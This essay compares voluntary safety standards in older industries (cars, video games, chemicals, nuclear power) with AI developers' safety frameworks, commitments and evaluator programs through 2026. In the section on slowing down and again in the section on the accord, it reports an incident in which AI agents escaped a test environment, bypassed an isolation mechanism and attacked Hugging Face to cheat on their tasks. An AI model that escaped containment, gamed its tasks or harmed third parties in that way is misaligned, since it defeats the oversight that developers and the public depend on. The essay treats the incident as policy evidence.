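Firms spend heavily to win positions and loosen restrictions, but they sometimes also pay to follow voluntary standards, which are rules stricter than the law requires. Firms can adopt these standards alone or together. AI developers' safety frameworks are recent examples. There is more evidence about which standards worked in older industries, because firms there have had decades to keep or abandon them.

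### Why a market leader might pay for a standard

Rivals often share a reputation. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that favorable opinion of the US chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s, and that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Accidents at careless companies therefore hurt the reputations of careful ones too.

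The largest firm has the most to lose from a safety failure anywhere in its industry. Suppose a battery fire at any headset maker would cost the industry 100 in sales, with each maker losing in proportion to its market share. If a testing program costing 20 would prevent the fire, a maker with 60% of the market would save 60, so it would gain even if it paid for the whole program. A maker with 5% would save only 5, less than the program costs, so it will leave others to pay.

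Fear of regulation can have a similar effect, because a new law binds every firm, not just the one that provoked it. Jennifer Nash, in a chapter for the US National Academies, found that trade associations had imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government distrusted or thought unsafe. But Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when it fails to regulate itself, so each firm is tempted to leave the effort to others.

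A standard can also hurt rivals more than it hurts the leader. A testing lab that costs $10 million a year adds $2 to the cost of each headset for a maker that sells 5 million a year, and $100 for a maker that sells 100,000. The larger maker may therefore welcome a standard that requires every maker to have a lab. And some standards are cheap for the leader to adopt, as web encryption was for Google.

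King and Lenox add that a company with a poor record may join a program to look like companies with good records, and that after an accident it can say it followed accepted practice. Membership alone is therefore weak evidence that a company is careful.

### Ford's safety campaign and Volvo's belt

Researchers at Cornell University found that being thrown from a car in a crash more than doubled the risk of a significant injury, although many drivers in the early 1950s believed it would save their lives. Ford then compared 81 cars with seat belts to 81 similar cars without them, and concluded that belts reduced injuries by about 60%.

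In September 1955 Ford began advertising its 1956 cars as safer. Stronger door latches and a steering wheel that absorbed some of the force of a crash were standard, while seat belts and padding were optional. According to *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a study for the US Department of Transportation, Robert McNamara, the vice-president behind the campaign, had mixed motives. He cared about safety and warned that the government would step in if carmakers did not. He also had to sell a car that looked much like the previous year's, while General Motors (GM) had restyled its Chevrolets.

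GM, the market leader, had doubted that seat belts were useful and had refused to help pay for Cornell's research. But within a few months of Ford's announcement, GM was offering belts too, so competition between the two firms was briefly a race to the top.

Ford's safety campaign for its 1956 cars ended quickly. Chevrolet pulled ahead in sales that winter, and in January 1956 Ford's managers told their publicity staff to play down safety. By late summer the advertisements no longer mentioned it. Many in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell", according to The Henry Ford's museum page *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*.

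The sales figures give little support to that conclusion. Ford's factory sales fell by 25.5% in 1956, but the industry's fell by 26.6%, and Ford's share of new cars rose from 27.6% to 28.4%. About one Ford buyer in nine ordered belts. McNamara testified that Ford suddenly needed 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers that had been making about 50 a month. The campaign probably did Ford no harm, but Ronan goes a little too far in concluding that safety sold well, because nobody knows how many cars Ford would have sold with ordinary advertisements.

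Ronan also repeats consumer advocate Ralph Nader's account that GM executives pressed Ford to stop. They reportedly feared that talk of crashes would put people off driving altogether. If Nader is right, the reputation that carmakers shared gave the market leader a reason to oppose a safety standard.

The belts themselves had no common standard either. In 1955, a trade association that GM dominated had opposed writing one. The next year Consumers Union tested 39 brands, and two thirds failed, including belts offered on some of GM's own cars. Buyers could not tell by looking at a car's belts whether they would hold.

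Ford's belts crossed only the lap. In 1959 Volvo introduced the three-point belt, which also crosses the chest and which a driver can fasten with one hand. Its designer, Nils Bohlin, had worked on ejection seats at Saab. Volvo fitted the belt to the front seats of cars it sold in the Nordic countries. It charged other carmakers nothing to use its patent, but the belt was cheap to make and helped the company build a lasting reputation for safety.

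Most American carmakers did not use the design, even though the patent was free. Ronan estimates that no more than 5 to 7% of American buyers of 1956 cars paid for seat belts of any kind. Wisconsin passed a law in 1961 requiring belts in the front seats of new cars, and other states followed. American carmakers made front lap belts standard with their 1964 models, and a federal rule required front shoulder belts from 1968.

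In 1983, when almost every American car had seat belts, only about 14% of drivers used them. In 1984, New York became the first state to require people to wear them, and by 1987 about 42% of Americans did. The figure is now around 90%.

These numbers also weaken Ronan's claim that the ten-year delay after Ford's retreat caused 200,000 deaths. That estimate assumes belts would have prevented half of all road deaths, which would require nearly everyone to wear one. If only 14% had worn belts, the same calculation gives about 28,000 deaths.

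### *Mortal Kombat* and the game ratings

Nintendo tried to keep a strict standard while its main rival, Sega, did not. In September 1993 *Mortal Kombat*, a fighting game in which a winner could tear out the loser's heart, went on sale for Nintendo's and Sega's consoles. Nintendo, which approved every game for its console, made the publisher replace the blood with gray sweat and tone down the killings. Sega let players unlock the blood with a code and put an age rating of 13 on the box.

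Histories of the industry usually say that Sega's version outsold Nintendo's by two or three to one. Nintendo's rule on blood very probably cost it sales, though some reviewers also preferred the controls on Sega's version.

The game also alarmed politicians, and in December 1993 Senators Joe Lieberman and Herb Kohl held a hearing on video game violence, at which Nintendo and Sega attacked each other. Howard Lincoln of Nintendo of America said that Nintendo had removed the game's violence even though it expected Sega to keep it. Of these cases, this comes closest to raising a rival's costs, because Nintendo would have gained if the senators had forced Sega to accept a similar rule. Lieberman then introduced a bill to create a federal ratings body if the industry did not set up its own ratings system.

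The video game industry launched the Entertainment Software Rating Board in September 1994. The same month, Nintendo allowed the blood in *Mortal Kombat II*, with a warning on the box. The joint standard was looser than Nintendo's old rule because it relied on warning parents about violence instead of removing it. But a console maker could accept it without losing customers to a rival.

Video game publishers send the Entertainment Software Rating Board footage of a game's most extreme content, and raters assign an age category. The board can fine a publisher that hides content. A bigger threat is that console makers refuse unrated games and most large shops won't stock them. In 2005 players found a hidden sex scene in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*. The board changed the game's rating to adults only, and large chains stopped selling it.

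Shops were slow to enforce the ratings. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent unaccompanied children aged 13 to 16 to buy games rated M, for people 17 and over. In 2000, 85% of them succeeded. The figure was still 69% in 2003, but it fell to 42% by 2006, 20% in 2008 and 13% in 2011. By 2011, games had become harder for the children to buy than DVDs of R-rated films, which 38% could buy, or CDs with a warning about explicit lyrics, which 64% could buy.

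No law forced shops to improve. Several states tried to ban the sale of violent video games to minors, but courts blocked the laws, and the Supreme Court struck down California's in 2011. The threat of a law and the FTC's publication of its test results may still have helped. The tests measured only what shops did, though, so they didn't capture children playing copies that belonged to older siblings.

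### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Canadian chemical industry launched a safety and environmental program called Responsible Care the next year. The main US trade association adopted it in the late 1980s and made it a condition of membership.

The American version listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. King and Lenox note that a company could meet the waste-reduction requirement by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress, and their chief executives signed the results. A member of the association's board called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

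To find out whether the program worked, King and Lenox used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 American chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

Companies in the program started out dirtier than comparable companies outside it and improved more slowly. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but after the program began, improvement sped up only among companies outside it. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have turned public attention toward those companies.

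The finding that members did worse than nonmembers is less certain than the finding that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each company only with its own past, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test has little power because it relies only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

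Two later studies, covering 1988 to 2001, found that the program raised pollution but reduced accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that joining raised a plant's toxic pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the program. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that the program prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. With a different statistical method, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 accidents.

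An explosion hurts the company itself at once, while routine emissions mostly harm other people over many years. There is a similar contrast between brake checks and smog checks in Chile.

From 2005 the association required members to hire independent auditors. The best evidence so far shows no clear benefit from this requirement, though it should have solved the problem if companies had only been exaggerating their progress. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

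A likely reason is that auditors check companies against a standard that, as Vidovic and colleagues (2013) explained in an earlier paper, requires a company to have a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals but doesn't limit how much it may pollute. Companies renew their certificates every three years. Critics also doubted that the association would ever expel a member for breaking the codes, since it never had.

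King became more hopeful. In Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he credits the industry with responding constructively to his research and cites a later article, from 2005, which found that members were more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. But that article was published too early to judge the new audits. The American Chemistry Council, as the association is now called, reports that members have cut their sulfur oxide emissions by 45% since 2017. Without a comparison with other companies, that figure is little evidence of the program's effect.

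### Inspectors in the control room

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, the companies that ran American nuclear plants created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect one another. All of them joined. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's book and the main one on INPO, takes its title from their belief that another accident anywhere could ruin the whole industry.

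According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies, a team of about 20 people inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of them were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from other companies. They spent two weeks at the plant, watching the staff work and testing the operators in a simulator.

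INPO then graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 companies and read out every grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A plant graded 5 had to shut down, but INPO had not given that grade since the late 1980s.

The commission also credits Responsible Care with using peer pressure, with executives of leading chemical companies urging laggards to follow the codes. But chemical executives could cite their own companies' assessments, while nuclear executives had to answer for what engineers from other companies had seen.

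The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could use insurance and federal regulation, as well as embarrassment, to put pressure on companies. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) says that the industry's shared insurer could read INPO's inspection reports. INPO could also suspend a company's membership, which would make insurance harder to get, but it had never needed to. If it found serious problems at a plant, it told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. King and Lenox report that INPO had shared its assessment of a plant with the NRC twice, and that the NRC ordered one shutdown as a result.

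Plants became much more reliable. In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median plant produced over 91%, and most had none. Workers' radiation exposure and accident rates both fell to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

INPO attributes these gains to the industry's efforts with its support, but it is hard to tell how much INPO contributed. Every operator belonged, so there are no non-members to compare. The accident also changed what the regulator expected. Operators had a financial reason to improve anyway, because a plant that rarely shuts down sells more electricity.

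INPO also missed problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that corrosion had eaten deep into the reactor's lid. Nuclear safety engineer Lochbaum (2017) writes that only a thin layer of metal remained and that a breach could have caused a worse accident than Three Mile Island. Managers had repeatedly put off cleaning and inspection because of cost and pressure to restart the reactor. INPO made every plant study the case.

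Critics have also questioned the strength of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the regulator behind INPO. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reports that in September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules under an executive order meant to encourage new nuclear power. If the final rules weaken federal oversight, it will become clearer how much INPO can do by itself.

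### What separated the standards that held

| Case | Trigger | Rule | Monitoring | Penalty | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car safety: Ford (1956) and Volvo (1959) | Research on crash injuries | Safer parts and optional belts at Ford; a free belt design from Volvo | None before the laws | None before the laws | 5–7% of US buyers at most bought belts in 1956; about 14% of drivers wore them in 1983 |
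| Video games: age ratings (1994) | Senate hearings | A rating on every game | The board's raters, then FTC test purchases | Fines, and refusal by console makers and shops | Children's success in buying M-rated games fell from 85% to 13% |
| Chemicals: Responsible Care | Bhopal | Management practices, without pollution limits | Self-assessment, with outside audits from 2005 | Expulsion, in theory | More pollution but fewer accidents than at similar plants; no clear effect from audits |
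| Nuclear power: INPO | Three Mile Island | Performance objectives for plants | Peer inspection every two years | Grades read to other executives, then the insurer and regulator | Far fewer emergency shutdowns, with no comparison group |

Video game ratings and the nuclear industry's INPO standards held up best. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program survived but apparently did nothing to reduce pollution, and Ford gave up its car safety campaign within a year. Volvo's three-point seat belt became universal only with the help of laws.

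Shared reputation and fear of regulation explain why the chemical, nuclear and games industries all adopted standards, but not why the results differed. King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can check on firms and punish them. INPO's record suggests that the checkers can come from inside the industry if they examine what people actually do. Its inspectors watched people run a reactor. Similarly, the FTC tested whether young shoppers could buy games rated for older players. Responsible Care's auditors came from outside the industry, but they examined management systems.

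It is harder to rely on an industry to punish its own members, because a trade association depends on them and competition law may forbid it to penalize them. The more successful standards relied on outsiders for enforcement. For example, a shop could refuse to stock a game, and a regulator could close a reactor.

It also matters whether a firm can gain by ignoring the standard. Sega won customers when Nintendo banned blood, and Nintendo dropped the ban within about a year. American nuclear operators had little chance to take each other's customers this way, because regulation limited competition between them when INPO began. This makes INPO a doubtful model for platforms, whose owners compete directly for users. The game ratings are a closer match, because console makers are rivals and each controls what its own customers can buy.

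### Cases that nobody studies

Four famous cases can't prove any of this. They differ in too many ways, and they are famous partly because they began with a disaster or a scandal. After a disaster, companies spend more on safety and regulators tighten their rules, so a standard that did nothing could still seem to work. Standards that failed without attracting attention leave few records, like the forgotten market pioneers that Golder and Tellis had to search for in old magazines.

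Two less well-known examples suggest that a wider sample of voluntary standards might include failures. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program. The commission's chairman ended the program during the 2008 financial crisis and called it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities had fought off regulation of toxic coal ash and adopted a voluntary plan for managing it instead. In December 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

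The dam belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which also runs nuclear plants and is a member of INPO. Engineers from other companies were inspecting the TVA's reactors every two years, while the federal government had left the industry to manage coal ash under its own plan.

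## Voluntary safety commitments by AI developers

AI developers have also written safety rules for themselves. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, built its strategy on the hope that its rules would spread. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a careful company can make a whole industry more careful by competing in it. Rivals have since adopted practices like Anthropic's, though often in a weaker form. But the leading developers, including Anthropic, have written exceptions into their rules that apply if a rival is careless.

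### The case for a race to the top

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains that by a "race to the top" he doesn't mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He means showing that careful practices are possible and using competition to push rivals into adopting them. His argument rests on four claims:

1. A safety-minded company has the most influence if it is at the frontier, meaning among the developers of the most capable models.
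2. Rivals copy its safety practices.
3. Staff and customers reward those practices, which gives rivals a reason to copy them.
4. The copying lowers the risk from AI by more than the company raises it by speeding up the race.

A company at the frontier has the most capable models to test, and its success shows rivals that they can take the same precautions and still compete. Yet WhatsApp took its encryption from Signal, a small nonprofit, and Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can also start a race to the top from behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, counts this against Anthropic's strategy, which he describes as racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) so that it can also raise rivals' standards. Amodei could reply that rivals will adopt an expensive precaution only if they see a successful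 company using it. That gives a company good reason to stay near the front, but less reason to lead.

How much copying helps also depends on the practice being copied. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's own standard is "woefully inadequate". If he is right, an industry that matched it would still be unsafe, though the risk could be lower. Amodei doesn't rely on copying alone, since he also wants laws that require testing and outside evaluation. Copying would backfire if it persuaded lawmakers that such laws were unnecessary.

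Amodei's evidence that responsible practices are rewarded comes mainly from hiring. When a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few messages, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz worries that people who want a job at Anthropic may praise whatever they think it values, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits want. The rivals might adopt the practice anyway, but they would have little reason to keep it once they noticed the mistake.

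Customers' preferences are harder to judge. After Anthropic refused the Defense Department's terms in February 2026, its Claude app became the top free app in Apple's US App Store, so some consumers will reward a stand that makes the news. The department, also a customer, wanted fewer limits. Few customers of either kind will ever read a developer's safety policy.

The claim about speed is the hardest to defend, and Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". To illustrate with invented numbers, if the chance of a catastrophe would be 20% without Anthropic, competition from Anthropic brings powerful AI a year sooner, and each lost month of safety research adds half a percentage point, the risk rises to 26%. Rivals would then have to copy enough of Anthropic's safety practices to cut that risk by almost a quarter just to bring it back to 20%. Nobody has measured the real values.

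Anthropic's defenders can answer that the race would have happened anyway. The company had an early version of Claude in 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid speeding up the field, but OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and the race began without Anthropic. This answer was stronger when Anthropic was behind, but Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning by September 2026.

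### What rivals copied

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted AI models into safety levels, inspired by the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Tests would show when a model was reaching a higher level, and Anthropic had to have stronger precautions ready by then. It promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if they weren't.

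OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The table compares the first versions. "Effective compute" means the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of danger | Numbered safety levels | Low, medium, high or critical, in four areas | Critical capability levels, in four areas |
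| Test again when effective compute grows | Fourfold | Twofold | Sixfold |
| If safeguards are not good enough | Pause training or delay release | Don't release a model still rated high; stop developing one still rated critical | Put the model on hold, or take other measures |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all committed to look for dangerous abilities, set thresholds in advance and tie each threshold to safeguards. They differed in how strictly they bound themselves. OpenAI promised to test more often than Anthropic, and Google left itself an alternative to stopping.

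Anthropic's example was probably only one reason for the similarity. The evaluators now called METR had helped develop the idea and promoted it to the industry. The British government asked leading developers to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

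Anthropic's policy first required stronger safeguards in May 2025, when the company could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic added classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests. In July, OpenAI applied its own safeguards for high-risk models to a new product, ChatGPT agent.

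In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that safety classifiers made up close to 5% of the cost of running some models. He wrote that some rivals had no classifiers and that nothing stopped the others from removing theirs to save money, which he called a possible prisoner's dilemma.

### Exceptions for careless rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly acknowledge that it was making an adjustment, and check that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

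Anthropic had written such an exception before OpenAI, in a footnote to its October 2024 policy. It wrote that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because its own model would then add little to the risk. If it did so, it would also have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. Google wrote in February 2025 that whether it followed its framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar rules. Within seven months, all three companies had made some of their safety commitments conditional on what their rivals did.

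The reasoning behind the exceptions is sound for only some dangers. If one chatbot already explains how to make a weapon, a second that does the same adds little danger, since a terrorist needs only one. But each company separately runs the risk that its AI system will escape its control. If one careless developer has a 10% chance of such an accident, a second equally careless one raises the total chance to 19%.

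OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay stronger than the careless rival's doesn't remove the problem either. If OpenAI's usual safeguards rate 10 out of 10 and the rival's rate 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still meet that condition. The other conditions might prevent this, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met them.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause development. The new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it believes it is leading the AI race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant. Otherwise, it aims to match or exceed its rivals' safety efforts.

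Anthropic argued that if careful companies stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The company also said that the science of testing was too immature to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, and that it could not reach the highest levels of security without government help. In return, it promised to publish detailed reports on its models' risks every three to six months and to have some of them reviewed externally.

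Kaplan's argument matches the headset example, in which a company that tests alone ends up with 20 instead of 50. But it weakens the case for a race to the top, because a company that promises only to match its rivals gives them no higher standard to copy. Anthropic already had strong competitors when it published the promise to pause in 2023, so the competition it cited was no surprise.

### Grading the 2023 promises

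In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test their models for dangers before release, publish what those models could and couldn't do, and protect the models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring system and searched for public evidence that each of the 16 companies had kept them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

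The study measured what companies disclosed, which is all that outsiders can check, so a company that scored zero may have protected its weights but kept its security measures secret. A high score also doesn't prove that a company took much care. OpenAI scored well although, according to the Financial Times, it had cut its testing time from months to days.

Rankings also depend on what is being assessed. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, had a panel of experts grade seven companies on safety more broadly. Anthropic came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI with a C.

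### The call to slow down

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI lost control of a swarm of AI agents. They broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, to cheat on their tasks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, Amodei (2026) cited this incident and the growing use of AI to build better AI as reasons to slow down. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. He wrote that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them.

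Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, developers in democratic countries would work with their governments to agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, those governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

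Martin reports in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI endorsed the call within 24 hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the plan for evaluators a "great idea" and promised to copy it. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) also quotes him as writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He acknowledged that safety work has significant costs but thought a slower pace would be well worth them.

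An endorsement is easy to give, however. Martin saw a prisoner's dilemma in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted to slow down without assurance that the other would not take advantage. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and AI stocks fell that week.

The plan's critics were more worried about who would write the rules. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially at the suggestion of the company in the lead. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, warned that a few powerful companies in one country would set limits for everyone. A leader can gain from a slower race, because a limit on everyone's pace may preserve its lead. This is a good reason to have somebody else set the limit, even if the limit is a good idea.

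### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies should have:

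- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff have fixed any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives everyone's reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

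The layers address a weakness, since a company that checks only its own work can overlook its mistakes. But the accord sets no threshold at which a company must stop, no limit on speed and no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a success in itself.

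The accord's signatories had already adopted several of its practices, as Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. OpenAI, for example, had a mechanism for isolating models from the internet before the Hugging Face attack, but the model involved bypassed it. The longer-lasting standards in older industries had outsiders who could punish a firm, such as shops that refused to stock unrated games, whereas the accord's auditors have no comparable power.

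### Outside assessors

Outside assessors could reveal whether companies keep their promises. METR had to explain, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had never meant to claim it had audited anyone. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff members workspace, company equipment and access to its internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

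Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It soon required some. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

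The concern is reasonable, and publishing such details might well speed up the race. But it shows how competition can limit openness even at a company that wants to be open. Readers have to take METR's word for much of its reasoning, though they at least know that evidence is missing.

OpenAI introduced its version of embedded assessment in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine human control. Apollo has the right to publicly explain what limits OpenAI placed on its work, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests of model behavior, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

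The assessors got less than the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

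Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI for choosing credible partners when nobody was forcing it to. But he noted that the company presented the program as meeting the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. The accord asks for an outside evaluator without specifying employee-like access, so it may have been an easier standard for OpenAI to meet. Anthropic's example did influence OpenAI, its main rival, to embed outside evaluators, but OpenAI did not fully match the access Anthropic gave them.

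### A six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted more time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

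Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effect of the six-week delay for the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used. The group's model suggests that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because the delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, while Anthropic's other research continues.

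Anthropic also adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help develop better ones. This wait sounds shorter than the training delay but could have a larger effect because it applies again with each new model. Lifland estimates that keeping to it while AI increasingly improves itself would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

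Lifland welcomed both steps but thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, and probably an agreement with China. That fits Gan's model, in which one lab's restraint removed only a small part of the danger.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. In the comments on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether the company had finished training some models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake delay. METR's staff at Anthropic might be able to settle the question, if their access covers training plans and Anthropic lets them publish the answer.

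### Which promises cost something

A promise binds a company if it makes the company do something expensive that it would otherwise avoid. The table applies this test to the main cases.

| Action | Had the company promised it? | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers (2025) | Yes, in its scaling policy | Close to 5% of running costs for some models |
| Anthropic's refusal of the Defense Department's terms (2026) | No, but it kept limits already in its contract | Billions in lost business, by its own account |
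| Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos (2026) | No; it said its scaling policy didn't require this | Sales to the public |
| OpenAI's postponed share sale (2026) | No | A later stock market listing, though it was still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors |
| Outside assessors (2026) | Yes, but OpenAI gave less access than Altman had promised | Some secrecy, which both companies limited |
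| The White House accord (2026) | It is itself the promise | Little so far, since several practices already existed |
| Anthropic's training delay (2026) | No | A delay of at least six weeks to one model |

The classifiers are the clearest case of a safety framework requiring a company to do something expensive. Companies took most of the other expensive actions without an earlier promise requiring them to. Those actions still show care, and they are evidence against the idea that competition always forces firms to the lowest standard. But without a promise, rivals and the public can't count on a company to make the same decision again.

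The table omits the most demanding promise, Anthropic's pledge to pause, because the company replaced it before the pledge had ever stopped a model. The training delay in November resembled the pause Anthropic had pledged, but this time the company chose both the standard and the length of the delay, and it could have started training at any point without breaking a promise.

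## Norms set by governments, courts, employees and the public

A company can drop its own rules more easily than rules set by others. A parliament can ban a product, a court can strike down a default setting, and employees or the public can make a practice too embarrassing to continue. Where these outside limits work well, it matters much less which firm wins a new platform.

### The Brussels effect

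A law can become the norm in places where it has no legal force. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called the European Union's version of this the Brussels effect. As Bradford explains in *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), companies that have to follow strict EU rules in Europe often choose to follow them everywhere. Foreign governments may then copy the rules, sometimes because of lobbying by local companies that already comply.

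Bradford gives five conditions for a government to have this influence:

- Its market is so large that global companies can't afford to leave.
- It has the institutions to write and enforce rules.
- Its politicians want strict rules.
- The rules apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers.
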